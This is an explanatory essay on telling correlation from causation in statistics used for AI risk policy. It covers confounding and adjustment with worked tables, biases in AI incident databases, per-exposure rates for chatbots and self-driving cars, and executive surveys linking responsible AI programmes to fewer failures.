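# Correlation and Causation in the Statistics Cited in AI Risk Policy

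## What separates an observed association from the effect of a policy?

AI risk policy consists of the laws, standards and company commitments that people propose to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Arguments about it rely heavily on statistics, many of which are correlations, or associations, meaning that two things occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Causation is a stronger relation. If safety training causes fewer accidents, then adding the training will lower the number of accidents, but it may not if the two are merely correlated.

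Claims such as "labs with safety teams have fewer incidents" and "models scoring higher on benchmark X are safer" come up in arguments about AI risk policy. A lab is an organisation that develops AI models. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though the exact definition depends on the database. A safety team is one part of a safety programme, which is the set of teams, policies and controls an organisation uses to manage AI risk. A safety benchmark is a fixed test whose score is meant to indicate how safely a model behaves.

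A government could know that either claim is true and still not know what would happen if it made safety teams compulsory or set a minimum score. Whether that matters depends on how someone wants to use the number.

### Describing, predicting and making rules

Description is the least demanding use of a statistic. A researcher who publishes last year's incident rates at labs with and without safety teams needs sound definitions and careful counting, but does not have to explain why the rates differ. The same is true of a researcher who charts benchmark scores against recorded harms.

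Prediction also requires the pattern to last. An insurer can use the safety-team figure to predict which labs will file claims next year, even if the teams themselves prevent nothing. Perhaps cautious managers both hire safety staff and avoid risky products. A safety team would then be a sign of caution, which is enough for the insurer's prediction.

Some choices require knowing an effect, while others require only an association. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models, and the one with the higher benchmark score has the better safety record. If the score reflects how the model behaves in settings like the hospital's, the hospital can pick the higher scorer without knowing what produced the score. But if that model has the better record because its customers so far have been careful firms that use it for routine tasks, the record may not hold at the hospital. The hospital then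 needs to know what effect deploying the model itself would have.

That question arises with every rule. A legislator who cites the safety-team figure to support a mandate is claiming that labs without a safety team would have fewer incidents if the law required them to create one.

Economists were working on this distinction in the 1940s. *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) reproduces a 1941 note in which the economist Jakob Marschak separated "meteorological" forecasts of events nobody controls from "engineering" estimates of what a government policy would do. Marschak warned that the coefficients for the two often differ substantially in size. His colleague Trygve Haavelmo compared an astronomer, who can only watch, with a planner, who can change part of the system.

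Haavelmo's 1943 paper shows how an observed association can differ from the effect of a policy. In his model, consumption depends on income, while income is the sum of consumption and investment. In a simplified version with invented figures, households spend 50 cents of each extra dollar of income, investment varies at random, and consumer spending has random swings of its own that are just as large. Because these swings in spending also raise or lower income, a statistician who plots consumption against income will find a slope of 75 cents per dollar. That is the right figure for predicting consumption from income when nobody intervenes. But if the government adjusts its own spending to raise income by a dollar and hold it there, consumption rises by only 50 cents.

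### Conditioning and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl later introduced notation for the distinction. If X is the supposed cause (the lab has a safety team) and Y is the outcome (the lab has an incident), then P(Y | X) is the probability of an incident among labs that happen to have a team. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of an incident if someone gave every lab a team. Under the observational reading, a statistic describes P(Y | X), and under the interventional reading, it describes P(Y | do(X)).

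Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a certain value, while intervening on it means changing its value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) illustrate the difference in *The Effects of Interventions* with ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. If you look only at days with low sales, you find less crime because most of those days are cold. If you shut every ice cream shop, crime stays the same because the weather has not changed.

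In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the do-operator deletes every arrow that points into X and leaves the others in place. When someone sets ice cream sales by closing the shops, the weather no longer determines them. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces this operation to Haavelmo's 1943 procedure of changing only the equation that determines the controlled variable.

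A different notation starts from individual cases. It gives each lab two possible outcomes, Y(1) if it has a safety team and Y(0) if it does not. *Causality*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin, calls these potential outcomes because "only one will ultimately be realized". The effect of the team on that lab is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference directly, because a lab cannot both have and lack a team at the same time. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in the 1920s and credit Rubin with extending it to data from outside experiments. They add that, under some common assumptions, the potential outcomes approach is formally equivalent to the one that Haavelmo began and Pearl developed.

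Potential outcomes make it easy to see what a raw comparison contains. The gap between labs with and without teams is the sum of two parts:

- the treatment effect: how much the teams changed the incident rate at the labs that have them;
- the selection effect: how much the two groups of labs would have differed anyway, had none of them had a team.

Selection effects also arise from who enters the data. If labs with bad records decline to answer a survey, the results will make practices common among the labs that declined look better than they are.

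### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher has data on 200 labs. Half deploy their models to a limited set of users and half deploy widely.

| Deployment | Labs with a team | Of these, with an incident | Labs without a team | Of these, with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Wide | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All labs | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

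The incident rate is 10% among labs with limited deployment and 40% among labs with wide deployment, whether or not they have a safety team. In the bottom row, which combines the two groups, labs without a team have more than twice the incident rate of labs with one. That whole difference arises because labs with teams mostly have limited deployment, so it is not evidence that the teams reduce incidents.

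Assume for now that each lab decided how widely to deploy before considering a safety team, and that this decision influenced whether it set one up. Deployment is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) notes, the observational and interventional quantities differ whenever a confounder is unobserved or the analyst has not controlled for it.

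When the analyst has measured the confounder, the remedy is adjustment, which means comparing like with like and then averaging. Writing z for the level of deployment, the adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) P(z)

It helps to set this beside the ordinary rate, which the laws of probability also break down by z:

P(Y | X) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

The ordinary rate and the adjustment formula differ only in their weights. The ordinary rate for labs with teams uses the mix of deployment among those labs, which is 80% limited and 20% wide, and gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Labs without teams are 20% limited and 80% wide, which gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. For both groups, the adjustment formula uses the mix among all 200 labs, which is half limited and half wide, and gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. In potential-outcomes terms, the treatment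 effect of the teams is therefore zero, and the selection effect accounts for all 18 percentage points between the ordinary rates.

Adjustment can also reveal an effect that does not appear in the raw figures. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example of a drug and 700 patients. Among men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, against 87% of those who did not. Among women, the rates were 73% and 69%. But women took the drug far more often than men and were less likely to recover in general, so the pooled recovery rate was about 78% with the drug and 83% without it. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all patients gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does, a benefit of five percentage points.

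### When the formula holds

The formula gives the right answer only if z is chosen correctly, and the usual test is what Pearl calls the back-door criterion. No variable in z may be a consequence of X, and z must block every path in the causal diagram that connects X to Y through an arrow pointing into X. Those paths can make X and Y associated even when X has no effect on Y.

Adjusting for confounding does not always require measuring the root cause. Suppose that the caution of a lab's managers, which nobody has measured, leads them both to hire a safety team and to limit deployment. If caution affects incidents only through deployment, adjusting for deployment is enough. But if cautious managers also hire better engineers, who prevent incidents, adjusting for deployment leaves this second path open, and the adjusted figures are wrong too.

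There must also be labs with and without a safety team at every level of z. If every widely deploying lab had a safety team, there would be no data on how such labs fare without one, and any estimate would be an extrapolation.

Finally, the formula uses P(z) and P(Y | X, z) as they were before the policy, so it assumes that the policy changes neither the spread of deployment nor the way incidents depend on teams and deployment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out that being made to take a drug despite religious objections might affect recovery differently from being assigned it. Likewise, a team that a lab sets up because the law requires it may do different work from one that its managers wanted.

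### The same table with a different story

Now suppose that labs set up safety teams first, for reasons unrelated to risk, and the teams then persuaded most of their managers to limit deployment. Every number in the table stays the same, but deployment is now a mediator, a step through which the team affects incidents.

Adjusting for deployment would now be a mistake, because in this account teams prevent harm by changing labs' decisions about deployment, and the adjustment would remove that effect. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the raw figures show the effect of giving a lab a team, which cuts its chance of an incident from 34% to 16%. The same data can therefore support the conclusion that teams do nothing or that they roughly halve the risk, depending on how we assume the labs behaved.

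No statistical test on those three variables (team, deployment, incident) can choose between the accounts. Someone has to find out how the labs made their decisions. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) states the general principle that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational data cannot test. A bigger sample does not help, because with 200,000 labs in the same proportions, the percentages would be more precise but both accounts would still fit them equally well.

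A collider is a common effect of two things, and looking only at cases where it occurred can create a misleading association between them. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If you hear that at least one came up tails, and then learn that the first was heads, you know the second was tails, though neither coin influenced the other. Similarly, suppose newspapers write about an AI lab only if its safety team publishes research or it has had an incident. An analyst who builds a dataset from newspaper coverage will find that every lab in it without a team has had an incident. Teams will look protective even if they have no effect, because the dataset leaves out labs with neither a team nor an incident. Adjusting for a collider can cause the same bias as sampling on it, so adding more control variables does not always make an estimate more reliable.

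Reverse causation means that the outcome brings about the supposed cause. For example, a lab that has an incident may set up a safety team in response. If the data record only whether a lab has a team and whether it has ever had an incident, this makes teams look useless or even harmful. Knowing when the team was formed and when the incident happened would help a good deal, though a lab that expects an incident may set up a team before it happens.

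The people who developed these methods still see a use for statistical adjustment. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, so that chance decides who gets the treatment, but that carefully controlled nonrandomised data are a reasonable and necessary basis for estimating effects in many cases. Cinelli and colleagues warn, however, that researchers often assume, without enough justification, that a study has measured all the relevant confounders.

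### Audits, insurance and mandates

Return to the original story behind the table, in which teams do nothing. The 16% and 34% are still useful to some people.

A regulator with enough staff to audit 100 of the 200 labs would expect to reach 25 labs with incidents by choosing at random. Auditing the labs without safety teams would reach 34, so the association helps the regulator choose targets even though it is not causal. A regulator who knew about deployment could do better by auditing the widely deploying labs, 40 of which have incidents, and could then ignore safety teams. For choosing targets, a variable is useful to the extent that it predicts incidents. Whether the audits prevent incidents is a separate, causal question.

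An insurer is in a similar position. If each incident costs $10 million, the expected payout is $1.6 million for a lab with a team and $3.4 million for a lab without one, and the insurer can set premiums accordingly. Pearl notes that standard statistical methods handle this kind of prediction well as long as conditions stay the same. But the premiums themselves could change those conditions. Suppose the discount for having a team leads all 80 widely deploying labs without one to set one up. Then 48 of the 180 labs with teams have incidents, a rate of about 27%, while the insurer is charging them for a rate of 16%. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, the argument that a relation estimated under one policy may change when the policy changes, because people respond.

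A mandate would fail to reduce incidents even if every lab complied in good faith. A legislator who read the association as causal would expect compulsory teams to cut incidents at the 100 labs without them from 34 to 16, saving 18. But the adjusted rate of 25% implies 50 incidents across all 200 labs, the same number as before the law. The new teams would not change deployment, which causes the incidents in this example. The old association would also no longer help in choosing which labs to audit, since every lab would have a team.

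A policy's effect also depends on exactly what the law requires. Pearl argues that when a policy has side effects, the quantity to estimate is the effect of the whole policy, P(Y | do(policy)), rather than the effect of the one variable it was meant to change. The two might be fairly close for a law that requires safety teams and specifies their staff, powers and budget, but they could be far apart for a law that sets a minimum benchmark score. A developer could meet the minimum by making a model behave more safely in general or by training it on questions much like those in the test. The effect of a higher score therefore has no single value until someone specifies how developers would achieve it.

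## What do counts of AI incidents measure?

Finding out whether safety teams reduce incidents requires counting the incidents. The most cited count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that opened in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has much larger figures, with 435 incidents in January 2026, a peak at the time, and an average of 326 a month over six months.

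It is tempting to conclude that AI is getting more dangerous. But a count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles, users or queries. If any one of the three factors rises while the others stay the same, the count rises. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers cannot reliably tell from raw counts which factor has changed.

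### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually by sending in a news article. Editors decide whether it meets the database's definition of an incident, which covers alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system. They combine articles about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. According to Stanford HAI, checking by hand produces better records but is slow, and the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile events.

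The number of incidents in the database depends partly on what a few people look for. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted half of the 657 incidents recorded by May 2024. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton, an editor of the database, describes noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searching back through the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. An earlier roundup of his listed 108 additions for the three months to January 2026, so his search accounts for more than a third of the increase between the two periods. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched and should not be used to measure how often harm occurred.

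Some of those 148 incidents are also old, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. Editors keep adding cases to past years, so the count of 362 for 2025 will probably rise.

The OECD's monitor relies on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event's label changes. Another model compares each new event with existing ones and merges those that match.

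The software catches far more than human editors could, but it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to show up as a separate event. A death and the lawsuit that follows months later could become two incidents. In November 2024 the OECD also replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier cases since. Until it finishes, comparisons between counts from before and after that date will reflect changes in the software as well as changes in the world.

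The OECD adds on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That figure is hard to use because it would fall if harm became rarer, but also if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

### Where a harm can drop out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts that US users told them about in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough, but incident databases contain far fewer cases. The paper reports two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. In the OECD's monitor, it reports eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about the problem in general reduced these to one and three.

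A conversation in which a chatbot gives a harmful reply must pass through several stages before it is counted as an incident. Someone has to notice that the reply was harmful (detection), which is difficult because the conversation is private and the user may have found it comforting. If the user later comes to harm, a relative or doctor has to connect the harm with the chatbot (attribution), and they may never do so unless they look through the person's phone.

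Then someone has to write the connection down. A hospital may record a suicide attempt but leave out the chatbot because its forms have no place for one. Even a good record stays private until its holder discloses it. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by that December, that would be well over a million people a week, but nobody outside the company can identify individual cases from the percentage. Individual cases tend to become public when a family sues or talks to a journalist.

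The next step after disclosure is capture, in which a news outlet covers the case and the database's editors or software pick it up. Richards and colleagues note that the press favours surprising and controversial events, and that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents it covers. Finally, the case has to fall within the database's scope. If the user ignored the chatbot's reply and was not harmed, the AI Incident Database could accept the case as a near harm, while the OECD would call it a hazard.

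Small changes at each of these stages multiply into a large change in the count. Suppose half of the harms that reach each of the six stages (detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope) get through it. Then one harm in 64 reaches the database. If the share at each stage rises from 50% to 54%, perhaps because families and reporters have become more alert, the count rises by 59% with no change in the amount of harm. That is slightly more than the rise from 2024 to 2025.

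Nobody knows whether the share of AI failures that gets reported has risen or fallen. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports Atherton's view that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, accept that attention inflates the count but suspect a much larger opposite effect, in which the press covers a smaller share of failures because they become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The count exaggerates the growth in harm if Atherton's effect dominates and understates it if the other does.

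### What companies disclose themselves

Company filings are another possible source of information about AI risks, besides press reports. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe risks that would matter to a reasonable investor, and they can face liability for misstatements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used these filings to test how much of the incident record companies acknowledge. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples.

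For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include security holes and false output, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. According to the researchers, this is because a system failure costs the company money, whereas nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate.

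Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. The other incidents that count as covered match only a general warning about the same type of risk, so the researchers treat their coverage figure as an upper bound. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The filings also leave out many incidents because 6,771 of the 9,001 involve no company registered with the SEC. The analysis had to exclude OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's owner. Because the researchers started from incidents already in the databases, they could not count the harms the databases missed.

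### Why large companies lead the count

Agarwal and Nene counted the incidents in the AI Incident Database by the organisation that had deployed the system. Tesla had the most, with 39, followed by Facebook (36), Google (28), Amazon (21) and OpenAI (20). Richards and colleagues later found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of incidents, and that 41 incidents were Tesla crashes.

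These companies have so many users that they would lead the list even if their products were no worse than anyone else's. Cruise, a robotaxi company, had 12 incidents in the same ranking, less than a third of Tesla's number. But Cruise had only 950 vehicles when it recalled their software in late 2023, while Tesla had sold more than five million cars. Per vehicle, Cruise's count was over a thousand times higher. The per-vehicle comparison is also unfair, because Cruise's cars drove themselves around busy cities for much of the day, while a Tesla has a human driver who may seldom turn the software on. A fair comparison would use incidents per mile driven by each system on similar roads.

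Press attention, like size, raises a company's incident count. Readers recognise Tesla and Facebook, so a failure there makes a better story than the same failure at a small supplier. The records also tend to name the most visible company. Atherton told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, gets the blame, but reporters rarely find out which tool the scammers used. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, Booth reports, and any ranking by company leaves those developers out.

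A regulator who used the ranking to decide which companies take the least care would mostly be picking out the best-known ones. The companies at the top of the ranking may still be unsafe. The Tesla crashes happened, and investigators may well find a fault in the software.

### How a count can rise while the rate falls

Dividing a count of incidents by exposure, such as the number of users, can reverse the trend. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If the number grew linearly between those dates, the average was about 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025.

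| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| Average weekly ChatGPT users | 220 million | 575 million | +161% |
| Incidents per 100 million users | 106 | 63 | −41% |

The number of incidents rose by 55%, but incidents per user fell by about two fifths because the number of users grew faster. If the number of users had grown by only 20%, incidents per user would have risen by 29%.

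ChatGPT's user numbers show how fast one very popular product grew, but they are a poor measure of exposure for the whole database, which includes car crashes, wrongful arrests and scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person). The calculation also assumes that the same share of harms reached the database in both years. Harm per user would have risen by 19% if that share had halved, and fallen by 60% if it had grown by half.

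The rate of incidents can also fall while their total number rises. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot cares about the risk per conversation, but a health service treating the people harmed needs to know the total.

### Attempts to estimate the rate

In 2026, several groups tried to divide incidents by usage properly. Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI models. They averaged four indicators of incidents: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic. They measured usage by combining figures on users, messages, business spending and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19 times its 2023 level, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%.

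The evidence that the ratio fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. The researchers recalculated it after leaving out one or two of the indicators, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the companies' own disclosures as evidence of incidents, and those disclosures have gaps in 2023. The ratio of OpenAI's content-moderation figures to the number of ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The researchers note that a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, which could hide a larger improvement. Their usage index could instead exaggerate the improvement, because newer models often use many more tokens on the same question, and the index counts these as extra use.

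The incident index also combines lawsuits, which allege harm, with banned accounts, which may mean that the company prevented harm. It has only three annual data points, and the researchers call the exercise descriptive. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although AI agents are becoming harder to insure, according to the report.

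Mengesha and colleagues had a narrower task, so their assumptions are easier to follow. They estimated that the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Over the same period, they estimated that harmful or inadequate replies increased by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share of conversations with such replies fell from 60% to 33%.

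That drop comes entirely from OpenAI's assessments of its own models. The researchers inferred from them that ChatGPT gave an undesired reply about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then applied these figures to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. If a competitor's chatbot improved more slowly, the true rate fell by less. To allow for such errors, the researchers ran their calculation many times with different values. The results gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive, and a 10% probability that both had risen.

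Nobody knows how many people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They adjusted the number of incidents for these stars and for how often people searched Google for the word "deepfake". The adjusted count moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there, about a year before the raw count surged. However, stars measure a tool's popularity among programmers, and a scammer can use a tool thousands of times without giving it a star. For deepfake scams in particular, Mengesha and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to support any trend.

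A separate correction deals with late reports. If 60% of the incidents from a typical month enter a database within three months, and 30 incidents from this March have appeared by June, the best estimate for March is 50. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, and Abraham and colleagues applied it to AI incidents. They found delays ranging from a median of one day for recent deepfake cases to an average of 170 days for self-driving cars. The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and a deliberate search through old newspapers, like the one for Kosovo, breaks that assumption. It also does not account for harms that nobody ever reports.

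### When more reports are a good sign

Hospitals faced this problem before AI companies did. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led units to have fewer, but they had more on record. Her explanation was that nurses in those units felt safe enough to report and discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere kept quiet. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals*, found that English hospitals that reported more incidents also scored better on measures of safety culture. But reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates, so frequent reporting may indicate openness but not better results for patients.

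The same thing could happen at AI companies. A lab that hires people to look for failures will find more of them, so its safety programme could raise the number of incidents recorded while lowering the number that actually occur. This problem also affects surveys that link safety programmes to incidents.

The number of reports also depends on what happens to the people who make them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine US industries. They distinguish systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies to account, and found few that manage both, because people who fear a fine tend not to volunteer their mistakes. US aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability.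 Reports to such a system might increase suddenly only because pilots had come to trust it.

### What the new reporting laws will do to the count

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the state. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

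These laws will not produce a full count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. They don't cover most cases in the public databases, such as a deepfake scam or a lawyer's invented citation. Neither law requires individual reports to be made public, so the databases may hardly change.

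The official count will start at zero, so any reports in the first year will be an increase, whatever has happened to safety. The numbers may be so small that a rise from two reports to four looks like a doubling of risk. Later, the count could rise as companies learn what the law covers, or fall as lawyers learn to interpret it narrowly. Because the laws take effect on different dates, researchers may eventually be able to treat them as a natural experiment, but only if they can measure harm in a way that the laws do not affect.

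Official pressure to disclose risks may make the disclosures less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies' warnings about cyber risks were associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance on disclosing these risks in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened.

### Driving, where someone measures exposure

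Self-driving cars are the main exception to the shortage of good data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, with penalties for those that do not. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check the AI Incident Database. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database listed at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant correlation either.

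Some of this mismatch may arise because the database also includes Tesla crashes and a few incidents outside California. Even so, someone who used the database to track the safety of self-driving cars in California would have learned almost nothing about how the number of collisions rose and fell.

Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage records to calculate incidents per million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was flat and the rate drifted downwards, which they take as a sign that growth in driving rather than worsening safety explains the number of incidents. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant. If the true rate had been constant, chance alone would produce a trend at least that large about 27% of the time.

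Crash rates per mile can also mislead. In 2017 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system and reported that the crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. The regulator had counted crashes in which an airbag went off and divided by the miles driven, which gave 1.3 per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after it.

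Quality Control Systems, a research firm, sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. It found that for many cars Tesla had not supplied all the mileage from before Autosteer was installed, and that the regulator had in effect treated the missing miles as zero. Suppose a fleet drove 20 million miles before it got Autosteer and had 16 crashes, a rate of 0.8 per million miles. If the records show only 12 million of those miles, the rate appears to be about 1.3. If the true rate stayed at 0.8 after installation, it would then appear to have fallen by about 40%.

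Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records. Among those, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had discarded most of the data. The objection is partly fair, because the cars with complete records may not have been typical of the rest, so the 59% is no better an estimate of Autosteer's effect. Even with perfect records, the analysis would still have compared the same cars at different times, as their drivers gained experience and the cars got older.

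The robotaxi company Waymo has much better figures. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

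The researchers, who work for Waymo, adjusted the human figures in several ways. They left out motorways, where Waymo's cars were not yet carrying passengers without a driver, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where those cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. They also raised the number of human crashes to account for those that are never reported to the police, since Waymo has to report even minor collisions. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but if police miss a third of injury crashes, omitting it would only lower the 92% to 88%.

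The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern brakes, so the comparison is between a Waymo mile and a typical human mile in those places. To estimate how many injuries admitting robotaxis would prevent, a city also needs to know whose driving they would replace. If most passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, or a taxi with a sober professional driver, robotaxis would prevent fewer injuries than the crash rates suggest.

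## Do organisations with AI safety programmes have fewer incidents because of them?

Much of the published evidence that safety programmes work comes from firms that sell help with them. Two accounting firms, a management consultancy and a technology company have released figures in which organisations with better programmes or controls do better, by margins ranging from 30% to several times. The firms' commercial interest is a reason to check how they produced the figures, though it does not make the figures wrong.

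### Two surveys of executives

In 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives about their companies' use of AI. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with a clear set of "responsible AI" principles experienced 30% fewer risks than those without one. Businesses usually call a safety programme "responsible AI", though the term also covers matters such as fairness and privacy.

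A "risk" here seems to mean a type of problem that had hurt the company, such as biased output or a failure to comply with AI regulations. If so, a company that received one complaint about bias would count the same as one that received a thousand. Almost all the companies (99%) reported losing money to AI risks, so the 30% is probably a difference in how many types of problem each executive listed, and is weak evidence of how often problems occurred.

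The same executive also reported both the company's principles and its problems. Someone who thinks well of their company may credit it with clear principles and also remember fewer problems. EY's results suggest that many of these executives do not know the subject well. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did no better than the rest.

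Another of EY's findings is a little more persuasive. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 of the 10 correct controls, while companies that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. Company size probably does not explain the difference, because large companies tend to have more controls and more money to lose, which would produce the opposite pattern. Bad management could explain it, since it might lead to both missing controls and large losses.

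The Boston Consulting Group and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed more than 1,000 executives in 2022. In *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, Mills, Singer and colleagues report that companies that expand their responsible AI programme before they expand their use of AI have nearly 30% fewer AI failures.

A company that prioritises its safety programme over expanding its use of AI will often have less AI in use when surveyed. If every AI application is equally likely to fail, a company with seven applications would average 30% fewer failures than a company with ten, even if its programme achieves nothing. Mills and colleagues themselves point out that companies with more mature AI run more applications and more complex ones, so more can go wrong. A fair comparison would use failures per application, which they do not report.

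Differences in detection could bias the result in the other direction. Nearly a quarter of the respondents reported AI failures, and Mills and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher because companies without a programme may not notice theirs. If so, the survey understates what programmes achieve. The survey data cannot show whether this bias or the one from exposure is larger.

The two surveys measured different things, so they don't confirm each other, and it is probably a coincidence that both arrived at about 30%. EY compared companies with and without written principles and counted risks, while BCG compared the order in which companies expanded and counted failures.

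### A simulation that assumes its answer

The accounting firm PwC reports a larger figure, based on simulated companies. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) compares companies that spend just enough to comply with regulations and companies that spend an extra 10% of their AI budget on a fuller programme. Across tens of thousands of simulated scenarios, the fuller programme reduced the chance of an AI incident by as much as 50%.

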